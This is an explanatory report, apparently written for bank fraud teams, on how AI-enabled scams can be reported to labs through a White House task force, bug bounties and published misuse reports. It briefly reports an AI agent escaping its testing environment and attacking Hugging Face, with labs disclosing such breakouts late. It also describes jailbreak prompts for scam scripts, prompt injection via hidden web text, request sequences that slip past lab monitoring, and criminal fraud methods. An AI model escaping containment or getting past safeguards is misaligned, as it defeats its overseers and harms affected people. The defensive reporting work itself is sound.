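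The White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name the developers involved but said they included makers of open-source models. Such developers would be useful in an anti-fraud group too. If Daniel's group ran an open model on its own computers, the developer would have no prompts to search and no account to ban, but it could still use the bank's description of the scam when training the next version.

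However, the group deals with software vulnerabilities. If scammers had used a flaw in the bank's app to empty the teacher's account, an American bank in the group could have reported it. But Daniel's group persuaded her to make the payments herself, so there is no bug for a developer to patch.

President Trump had ordered the Treasury Department, the cyber director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to set up the collaboration. The Treasury could be a good source of fraud knowledge, since its FinCEN unit receives banks' suspicious activity reports. It couldn't simply hand these to a lab, but officials could describe common methods without revealing who had reported what. They could do this through the collaboration if the government widened the collaboration's scope.

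### What the White House task force wants to know

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

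The AI task force looks promising for fraud teams because two of the people on it run organisations that deal with financial fraud. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as one of the leaders and the Treasury secretary as a member.

The task force's agenda is less promising because it does not include fraud as a subject in its own right. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Fraud could come up under the first or third.

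*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

The emphasis on speed follows several incidents that the labs disclosed late. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

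Michael's system is incident reporting in the Forum's sense, because the information goes from labs to the government. Banks cannot submit cases to it. A lab that learned about a large scam from a bank might report it under "other problems", but only if it thought the government wanted to know.

At a meeting on 12 November, task force members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes pointed out that these were discussions of possible approaches. The task force had not adopted a rule or given anyone new legal protection.

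Even if it does, the bank would have to persuade someone that a romance scam is a cyberattack, the same problem of definition it has under CISA 2015. And its report would go to the government, so someone would then have to pass it to the lab whose model the scammers used. The public accounts of the meeting do not mention such a step.

A fraud team might do best to approach the task force's law enforcement subcommittee, because police investigate many scams that would never qualify as cyberattacks. Clayton said that members had set up this subcommittee and two others, one to coordinate with infrastructure operators and one for incident reporting and response. So far, only the law enforcement subcommittee's title indicates what it will cover.

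### The missing cybersecurity agency

The White House's AI task force does not include CISA, the agency that normally works with infrastructure operators on cyber threats. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the task force could therefore have trouble working with those operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

The agency had already lost influence by then. An industry source said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that job cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source also thought its staff had less freedom to work with industry than before. The agency took part in early White House calls about AI models that can hack, but played a secondary role in the response.

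The government has also weakened some of the legal reassurance that the task force wants to offer. The Department of Homeland Security replaced an older council, where companies and officials discussed threats to infrastructure, with ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the old council's liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing center, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly. CISA 2015 is also about to expire, so a bank's lawyers have little reason to trust talk of reporting without legal fear.

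CISA's absence matters less for the teacher's case than for a hacked payment system, because the agency mainly deals with the security of computer systems. A romance scam would probably have gone to the police or the Federal Trade Commission anyway. But a bank that shares hacking intelligence with an official it trusts can at least ask that person where to send a fraud case. If the official has left and nobody has replaced them as the bank's contact, the bank has to go back to using a contact page.

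### What the companies agreed to in December

On 3 December 2026, task force officials met the six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By the end of the month, each company is to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor to check how safe its models are, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by then.

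Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors' work itself has no deadline. The controls are meant to check models' alignment and keep them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They therefore target what a model might do against its developer's wishes, whereas Daniel's chatbot did what its customer asked.

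The commitments the White House announced include no channel for reports from banks, police or other outsiders. An auditor could still ask a lab how many such reports it received, who read them and what changed afterwards. Whether any auditor does so will depend on the terms of the audit, which the companies have not yet published.

The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its charter was adopted on 15 October, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its reporting standards for labs are still under discussion. An American bank or trade association that wants those standards to cover evidence of fraud could make that case to the task force before the deadline.

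## Reporting a weakness through a bug bounty or disclosure programme

The bank's investigator can use a bug bounty without belonging to an industry body. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws that meet their published terms, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run more than one. A bounty's rules set out what evidence to send, which the labs' contact pages mostly don't, and the company has staff to assess the reports.

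But most of what she has on file won't earn a bounty, because bounties pay for flaws in an AI system. Wei and Heim distinguish flaws from incidents, which are events that caused harm or nearly did. The teacher's loss of £41,000 is an incident, whereas a way to open forty chatbot accounts with one stolen card is a flaw. The investigator therefore has to work out which weakness in the lab's product, if any, helped Daniel's group.

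### From report to reward

Suppose she has found the stolen-card trick. She first checks the scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for. Then she writes out steps its engineers can repeat. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a short proof of the flaw is more valuable than a video about its consequences. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI pays extra for good reports because a reliable proof isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could use it.

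Staff then triage the report by checking that the flaw is in scope, that it is new to them and that the steps work, and by judging how serious it is. Google warns that abuse reports may take longer than a week, because its staff have to investigate how a real attack would happen and what would motivate the attacker. A fraud investigator could help them with both questions.

The reward normally depends on severity. Google's abuse rules combine the probability of an attack with its likely impact, so a flaw rated high on probability and medium on impact earns between $3,133.70 and $5,000. The company decides the final amount.

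A bounty's secrecy terms can matter more to a bank than the payment. OpenAI's private biology bounty has the strictest terms. Its non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). If a fraud bounty had the same terms, an investigator might be unable to warn other banks about what she had found.

### Legal protection for the tester

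Testing a flaw can look like exploiting it, so many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules and act in good faith. HackerOne hosts Anthropic's bounties. It marks an older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed to new reports, as having HackerOne's "gold standard" safe harbour, but the separate marker for AI safe harbour is blank. Under the rules of its security bounty, Anthropic alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith.

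AI testing needs its own promise because much of it involves no hacking. If the investigator gets a chatbot to write a scam script, she has probably violated the usage policy without breaking into anything. A promise not to sue her for hacking wouldn't necessarily stop the lab from closing her account or the bank's.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. It can't stop the police from investigating under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and it doesn't release the bank from its duties to its customers. Google allows testers to target only their own accounts. If the investigator found Daniel's chatbot password in a victim's file and logged in, she would break the rules of Google's programme and probably those of any other.

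### Software bounties and safety bounties

The largest rewards are for conventional software flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its usual security rewards to as much as $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT. Exceptional flaws can still earn up to $100,000, and new bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, Pogorelec reports. The programme rewarded 409 issues between April 2023 and spring 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*.

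Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email to a separate address. Anthropic describes its bounties as private on its transparency hub, but it also links to a direct submission form for the security programme, so an outsider who finds a software flaw can try that first.

The programmes for AI safety and abuse are narrower.

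| Programme | What it accepts | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account checks and bans | $7,500 | Researchers who apply through the bounty host Bugcrowd |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on a whole set of biology questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
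| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyber attacks | None in the announcement | Security researchers, through HackerOne |
| Google's AI programme | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Outside researchers |
| Google's abuse programme | Techniques for misusing a product at scale | $13,337 | Anyone outside Russia and sanctioned territories |

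*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) sets the scope of OpenAI's public programme. To earn the top reward, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend clear steps for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI doubled the biology reward from $25,000 in July (*OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI, 2026).

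Google moved AI flaws out of its abuse programme in October 2025, and the abuse terms in the table come from rules that predate the move. The basic reward for an AI flaw is up to $20,000 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), and bonuses can raise the total to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

Some frauds do fit these programmes. If the gold-trading club's website contained hidden text that made the teacher's AI assistant pay the release fee, OpenAI could reward whoever reported it, as long as the trick worked at least half the time. Google accepts reports of certain attacks that let someone place a convincing phishing page on a Google-branded site. Both attacks manipulate a company's software, which Daniel's group did not need to do.

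Published bug bounty figures contain little information about fraud. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers across all its programmes in 2025. One invitation-only event on AI brought in more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. These figures don't show how many flaws Google fixed or how many involved scams.

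### A prompt that reliably produces scam scripts

The investigator might have a prompt that gets a chatbot to write the "compliance officer" script nine times out of ten. This weakness is easy to demonstrate, but none of the three companies clearly offers to pay for a report of it.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty, but it may make an exception for a flaw that creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". She could point to the £97,000 that three customers lost. OpenAI might reply that the customers weren't harmed as users of ChatGPT, and that teaching a model to refuse such requests isn't a discrete step.

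Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme tests classifiers that cover fraud and scams only when malware or some other cyber element is involved. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the activities outside this scope, but it doesn't invite bounty hunters to test those classifiers. An investigator who finds a weakness there can still email the prompt to Anthropic, which would let staff replicate the problem, unlike a victim's screenshot.

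Google also wants jailbreaks reported, but through the reporting buttons in its products. SecurityWeek reported that Google told researchers a reward programme was the wrong format for content problems. Another option is 0din, an outside bounty programme that lists models from several developers and has a jailbreak category, with exclusions that vary by model.

Even if fraud were in scope, a lab's security staff might not rate her prompt as serious. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that considers four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If it takes them no further than their existing tools, scoring stops and it gets the lowest rating. A script that a scammer could copy from last year's case would probably get that rating,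 however much money victims had lost to it.

### A series of harmless-looking requests

The second finding is how Daniel's group used its chatbot. Over several weeks, one customer asks for translations of affectionate messages, a welcome page for a trading club, a polite explanation of a withdrawal fee, and advice on answering a bank's questions. An engineer who repeated any one of these requests would see the model being helpful.

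All three companies would probably reject this as a bounty report. OpenAI requires a consistently reproducible issue, and the investigator can't point to an answer that the model should have refused. Google's older rules exclude harmful uses of AI that are already possible with other tools, and people ran romance scams before chatbots existed.

She might improve her chances by reporting a repeatable technique instead of a single case, as an example in Google's abuse rules suggests. A technique for posting fake Google Maps reviews in large numbers without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report about one business with suspicious ratings does not. By analogy, she would have to show that a particular sequence of requests gets past a lab's monitoring no matter who sends it. She could spend weeks running a mock scam between her own accounts and still not know whether the lab had detected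 it, because a lab can flag an account without telling its owner.

She should instead report this finding directly to the lab, with the full conversations and the losses. It could be the most useful of the three to the people who build fraud classifiers.

### A weakness in account sign-up

The stolen-card trick has the best chance of a reward. OpenAI explicitly accepts reports of ways to manipulate the signals it uses to decide whether to trust an account, and of ways to evade suspensions and bans. Google would probably consider a similar flaw under its abuse rules. Anthropic's security bounty might cover the trick if a bug in the code makes it possible. But a lenient limit on accounts per card is a business decision, and the staff who handle payment fraud would be better placed to change it.

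A bank may be the first to notice such a weakness. Its records could show that one stolen card paid for forty subscriptions in an evening, each under a different name. But they wouldn't show how the fraudsters got past the checks, which the lab needs to know to reproduce the problem. After checking that the programme's rules allow it, the investigator could ask the bank's security team to test the sign-up process with the bank's own cards. If the fraudsters paid forty people to register, there may be no technical flaw.

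The reward is small compared with what a fraud ring could earn from the flaw. OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for a safety issue, and its maximum security payout is about 23 times that. The small reward probably won't deter a bank, which wants to stop the fraud anyway, but a freelance researcher might prefer to look for software bugs.

### Why repeatable flaws are easier to reward

OpenAI's first bug bounty, launched in 2023, excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Engineers can confirm that a discrete bug exists, recognise duplicate reports of it and test whether their fix worked. These steps are all difficult with a scam that depends on who is asking and why.

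Long schemes are also more likely to fail reliability tests. Suppose a scam needs 20 answers from the model, and each has a 95% chance of being what the scammer wants. The chance of getting all 20 on the first attempt is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which would fail the 50% test that OpenAI applies to hijacked agents. A single prompt with 95% reliability would pass. But the long scheme is no less dangerous, because a scammer who gets a bad answer can ask again.

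Labs pay for some jailbreaks, using tests they define themselves. OpenAI's biology bounty required a single prompt that, in a new chat, got answers to five set questions without triggering moderation. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in an invitation-only programme in 2024. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a 2025 programme, also by invitation, that offered up to $25,000.

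A lab could design a similar challenge for fraud. Testers would try to take an imaginary victim from the first message to the release fee, and the lab would pay those who got past its safeguards. The lab would also have to run honest conversations through the same safeguards, because it could otherwise stop the testers by blocking legitimate users too, such as people translating love letters.

Labs have a fair reason to start with biology, where one success could contribute to many deaths. They may also fear getting too many reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google suspended its bounty for open-source software after a flood of poor AI-generated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027. A bounty for anything that looks like a scam would be at least as easy to flood.

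### An extortionist who claimed bounties

Criminals can also use bounty programmes. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic doesn't say that it confirmed the payments. The attacker also appeared to collect bounty submissions in bulk to learn about particular targets.

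A fraud ring could exploit a sign-up weakness for months and then sell it to the lab just before somebody else reported it. The lab would still be better off knowing, but before it pays, it should check whether the accounts in the report have a history of fraud. A bank that submits a bounty report should leave out victims' conversations, since it can usually demonstrate the flaw without them.

### A proposal for reporting flaws to every lab

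*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader system. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct. AI companies would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and offer legal safe harbours to the people who report them. New infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

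This would help the investigator most with her scam prompt. She could fill in one form that would go to every affected lab, with some assurance that nobody would sue her. It would help less with the series of harmless-looking requests. A wider scope might get that report accepted, but because the form is for flaws, she would still have to say what the model or the monitoring did wrong.

Labs have moved some way in this direction, whether or not the paper influenced them. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI now has a public programme for reporting safety and abuse problems, and Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne. Anthropic hopes its severity scale will become a shared standard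 for labs and governments. SecurityWeek reports that it recently hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to head vulnerability disclosure.

Progress on a shared channel for reporting to several labs at once has been slower. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members exchange information about vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't submit any. The investigator would still have to send the same scam prompt to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately, and check each company's rules before testing it.

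## Reading the labs' published misuse reports

Labs publish misuse reports describing some of the abuse they have found on their own services. The bank's investigator can read these without joining an exchange or signing anything, and may find a scam that resembles Daniel's. But each report describes only a few cases, and the lab rarely gives the total, so the reports are more useful for learning how criminals use AI than for estimating how often they do.

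### From government hackers to scam compounds

OpenAI published its first misuse report, about hackers with ties to governments, in February 2024, and Microsoft published a companion piece the same day. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) still concentrated on state-linked hacking and covert influence campaigns.

OpenAI's reports first covered scams in February 2025, a year after the first report. OpenAI described a new criminal operation in Cambodia that looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers replied to the men's social media posts about golf and used ChatGPT to write messages for a romance scam. In June, OpenAI included a likely "task scam" among ten cases. Victims of these scams do trivial online jobs and then have to pay to collect their supposed earnings. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks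 of all kinds.

In 2026 OpenAI moved towards shorter reports on one or two cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* appeared in June, followed in July by the report on the Cambodian scam case, the only one of the 2026 reports listed here that is about fraud. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* came out in August and *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September. The newest misuse report from any of the large labs appears to be OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, which covers influence operations from Russia and Iran.

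Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and a much longer one in September 2026. Google and Microsoft also investigate attacks on their customers' systems, so their reports can cover things a lab can't see in its chat records. In July 2026, Microsoft described how hackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to steal data and deliver malware to guests. Two months later, Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that used the same method and explained how the group had used Claude to build and repair its tools.

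Labs also read one another's reports. OpenAI used an Anthropic report to work out that an influence operation on Claude belonged to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. A bank can compare a report with its own cases in the same way, as long as the report contains details specific enough to match.

### How a case gets into a report

A case has to pass through several stages before the public can read about it, and most abuse probably never gets that far. First, the lab has to detect it. Anthropic's August 2025 report is unusually informative about how the company detected the cases it describes.

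| How Anthropic found the activity | Case |
|---|---|
| Staff went looking for it without a specific alert | Data extortion against at least 17 organisations; a Chinese hacking campaign in Vietnam |
| Clio, a tool that analyses usage automatically while protecting users' privacy | A Russian-speaking malware developer |
| Public reports and private intelligence partners | North Koreans in remote jobs under false identities |
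| Automated checks on new accounts | A North Korean malware campaign |
| A lead from an independent researcher | A romance scam bot |

Investigators then look for connected accounts and check what they can outside the lab. When OpenAI suspected that several law firms were fake, its staff found street addresses that didn't seem to exist, the same "attorneys" working at more than one firm, and no evidence of state bar licences.

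Attribution is often only a judgement about where the users were. OpenAI placed another scam network "very likely" in Cambodia, and some of the network's users had made attribution easier by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Anthropic gives a confidence level for some of its attributions. For example, it had medium confidence that a government contractor ran one Chinese surveillance operation. A fraud team shouldn't treat such a judgement as identifying a suspect.

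Neither lab describes its legal review, but some of the editing looks like the result of one. OpenAI blacks out victims' details in its screenshots. In 2025 Anthropic illustrated its cases with simulated prompts instead of the criminals' own. In September 2026 it withheld the names of research institutions in its biology cases because it did not claim that the scientists had meant any harm. Security concerns may explain some of these choices just as well.

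Finally, the labs choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Daniel's group would have trouble meeting that standard because it translated messages, which is what most scammers do with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's October 2025 report. So an investigator who finds nothing like her case in the reports can't conclude that the scammers worked without AI or that the lab has never seen the method.

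### What the reports contain about fraud

Anthropic's August 2025 report has four fraud cases, and in all of them the criminals were selling a service or building tools.

One person on a Russian-speaking hacking forum used Claude to sort through stealer logs, the files that malware collects from infected computers. The system categorized the websites victims visited and ranked them by how often they went there, which could help a fraudster choose whom to target and what story to tell them. A Spanish speaker who ran an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rotate between three services that test whether a card still works and to add delays between batches. A payment firm could look for that pattern in its own records.

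The romance scam bot is closest to Daniel's case. It ran on Telegram, had more than 10,000 monthly users, and offered several companies' models. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. A user could upload a target's picture and ask for a compliment. Anthropic doesn't name the researcher who provided the lead, but it links to a post on the fraud blog Frank on Fraud. This is a rare public example of information from fraud specialists apparently starting a lab's investigation without going through a large platform.

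The fourth case concerns a service for synthetic identities, which mix real and invented details so that a fraudster can pass as a new customer. The published account of its tactics and impact repeats the stolen-card case word for word, presumably by mistake, so banks that want to know how the service worked learn little more than that it existed.

OpenAI's cases from October 2025 are mostly about scams. The networks probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts, and some workers asked about the penalties for online scams. A Nigerian group wanted to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media adverts. It pointed the model to a platform's terms of service and asked whether its adverts would comply. A trust-and-safety team could infer that a scam advert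 may follow every written rule about wording.

Two of the seven case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report are about scams. One describes "Date Bait", OpenAI's name for a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers advertised it as Klub Romantis, with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where a "mentor" pressed them to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers' daily report gave each man a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from him in the last payment.

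In the other case, "False Witness", scammers posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and offered to recover fraud victims' losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT to make fake bar membership cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from asking anyone else for help. Victims like the teacher would be obvious targets, so banks could warn them about such offers when they report the original fraud.

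The numbers in these accounts can be unreliable. OpenAI first describes Date Bait as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later writes that the scammers may have been interacting with hundreds of targets at a time. It took both figures from the scammers' own messages and couldn't verify them. It also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when the sum was worth roughly $1,200.

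Scams are one of seven harm areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report, but the scams chapter takes up less than 3% of the text and contains only one case, the dating-app network. Anthropic chose cases for their novelty, so readers can infer little from this about how much fraud it finds.

A fraud team that reads only the scams chapter will also miss some of the most useful material, which is in the chapter on hacking:

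- A French-speaking criminal ran a shop for stolen card records, with a map of the victims' addresses, on a web domain that imitated the French national police. The same platform made leaked data searchable, including about 400,000 telecoms customer records with bank account details.
- A Russian-speaking group automated the opening of accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Its bots solved the "are you human" tests, read the confirmation emails and got through identity checks, and the group stored the verified accounts for later.
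- The same group sent victims to copies of identity-verification pages. These passed everything on to the real service, so the victim completed a genuine check while the criminals captured the documents and the logged-in session.

The last method matters to a bank because its own records could show a customer who passed every check.

### Using "ping, zing, sting" on a case file

OpenAI has described most of its scam cases since June 2025 in terms of the ping (contact), the zing (emotion) and the sting (taking money or valuable information). The emotion may be love, greed or panic, any of which makes people easier to manipulate. The teacher's case divides up like this:

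| Stage | What happened to the teacher | Who outside the lab has evidence | What the lab may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping | She clicked on an advert and Daniel wrote to her | Social network, messaging platform | Requests for advert text and opening messages |
| Zing | Three weeks of affection, then supposed trading profits | The teacher, messaging platform | Translations of both sides of the chat; images of a trading screen |
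| Sting | A £500 deposit, larger transfers, a release fee | Her bank, the receiving banks | Payment instructions and excuses for the fee |

An investigator can use the stages to find gaps in her file. If she has evidence about the sting but none about the ping, she should ask the victim how the contact began, and perhaps the social network for the advert. She can also compare cases stage by stage. Daniel's group and the Date Bait network had different pings, but both invented fees at the end, so she might learn more from the wording of those demands than from the opening messages. Telling a lab at which stage she saw signs of a chatbot would help its staff choose what to search for.

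The stages don't fit everything. OpenAI notes that the zing sometimes comes in the same message as the ping. The teacher's £500 was a payment, but watching it "grow" also persuaded her to send more. The coaching call belongs partly to the sting, though it was meant to get past the bank rather than to stir up emotion. The model doesn't cover what happened to the money after it reached the four accounts, which is a large part of a bank's work.

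OpenAI also thinks that how scammers distribute their pings significantly affects whether a scam succeeds, however much AI they use elsewhere. In Date Bait, it saw the targeted adverts as an important driver. The argument is plausible, because well-translated messages are useless if nobody receives them, though a lab has an obvious interest in concluding that its model wasn't the decisive factor. In a case like the teacher's, getting the social network to remove the adverts might protect more people in the short term than getting a lab to close the accounts.

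### What 832 banned accounts can and can't show

Case studies can't show a trend, so Anthropic has also tried counting cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

For each account, they summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

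Traditional formulas multiply the components of risk, so a zero in one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added their components instead, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. This makes sense for deciding which cases deserve attention, but it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Their main findings were:

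- 560 of the accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware.
- 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network that the attacker has already entered. These accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.
- The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.
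- The number of techniques an attacker used said little about skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled and 20 for the most skilled.

The rise in risk is the most striking result, but better detection could produce it without any change in what criminals do. Suppose that 1,500 hackers misuse a model in each half of the year, and that 500 of them are higher-risk. The lab catches a fifth of them at first, and then gets better at catching the higher-risk ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

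| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk hackers caught | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Higher-risk hackers caught | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Higher-risk share of banned accounts | 33% | 56% |

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also point out that users were asking for more help with work inside networks, such as account discovery, which rose by 8.9%. That supports their view that behaviour changed, but less strongly than it might seem, since a lab that had got better at catching higher-risk hackers would also see more of the techniques those hackers favour.

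The sample can't show how common misuse is either. It leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, everyone it caught but knew too little about, and all the legitimate users needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic bans millions of accounts, so these 832 are a very small and unusual group.

Fraud teams should be especially careful with the 8.6% fall in phishing between the two halves of the study. The figure describes what a selected group of banned hackers asked one company's model to do, so it doesn't show that bank customers received fewer phishing messages. Someone like Daniel probably wouldn't appear in the data, because Anthropic would have banned him under its fraud rules rather than its cyber rules.

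Banks could use a similar count of accounts banned for fraud to learn which parts of a scam criminals most often use a model for. The count would need more detailed categories than ping, zing and sting, because nearly every romance scam would look the same under those three.

### Does ChatGPT spot more scams than it helps to run?

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. It said people make these checks millions of times a month, and that for every scam operation in the report, it had seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone.

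OpenAI doesn't explain in the report how it made the estimate, including whether it counted messages, conversations or people, which period it looked at, and how it recognised either kind of use. "Up to" could mean the top of a range or the figure for the best month.

The estimate also implies that scammers use ChatGPT often. If "millions" means at least two million checks a month, and there are at most three checks for each use in a scam, then scammers used ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. This assumes that OpenAI counted checks and scam uses in the same way.

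The true ratio of scam checks to scam uses may well be lower than 3 to 1. "Is this text message a scam?" is easy to recognise as a check, but a scammer's request to translate a love letter looks like anyone else's. If OpenAI recognised 90% of the checks but only half of the scam uses, a measured ratio of 3 to 1 would correspond to a real one of about 1.7 to 1.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A worried customer might ask about the same message five times, while a scammer might translate one message and send it to three hundred people. Some customers ask only after they have paid. To compare the effects, OpenAI would need to know how often the model gave the right answer, whether the customer followed its advice, and how much money was at stake. It has some evidence on the first, but for the rest it would need help from banks, which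 could ask customers who stopped a payment what had made them suspicious.

### What to take from a report

The reports differ a great deal in what a frontline team can search for.

| Report | Published traces of the fraud | Losses | Source of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | The Telegram bot's name | None given | An independent researcher, for the bot; not given for the other three cases |
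| OpenAI, October 2025 | None that software could match | None given | Not given |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Names of the fake dating services | Scammers' own figures, unverified | Not given |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | None that software could match | Total unknown; individual losses unverified | WhatsApp |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Domains, a proxy address, app packages and brand names, for the dating apps | None given | Not given |

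Indicators are the easiest part of a report to use, but they can be old. The dating-app network's proxy address was about five months old when Anthropic published it, so it was more useful for searching past records than for blocking new traffic. A payment firm could search old disputes for the apps' brand names and might find victims who never knew they had been talking to a machine.

Descriptions of methods stay useful longer. The bank's trainers could turn False Witness into a short exercise for staff who deal with fraud victims, and its analysts could check whether any recent customers had passed identity checks through a copied page.

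Signs of AI use are less dependable. The long dash, which many people treat as evidence that a chatbot wrote a text, is a weak sign because honest people use it too, and OpenAI found a scam network that had asked the model to leave it out. Investigators should give more weight to signs that are hard to explain any other way, such as a leftover line from the chatbot or a group chat in which supposed strangers all write in the same style.

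The five reports omit information that would help banks judge how much the reports matter. None gives the total number of fraud cases the lab investigated in the period, so readers can't tell whether four published cases came from ten or ten thousand. The labs can't count the scams they missed, but they could report how often an outsider noticed a scam before they did.

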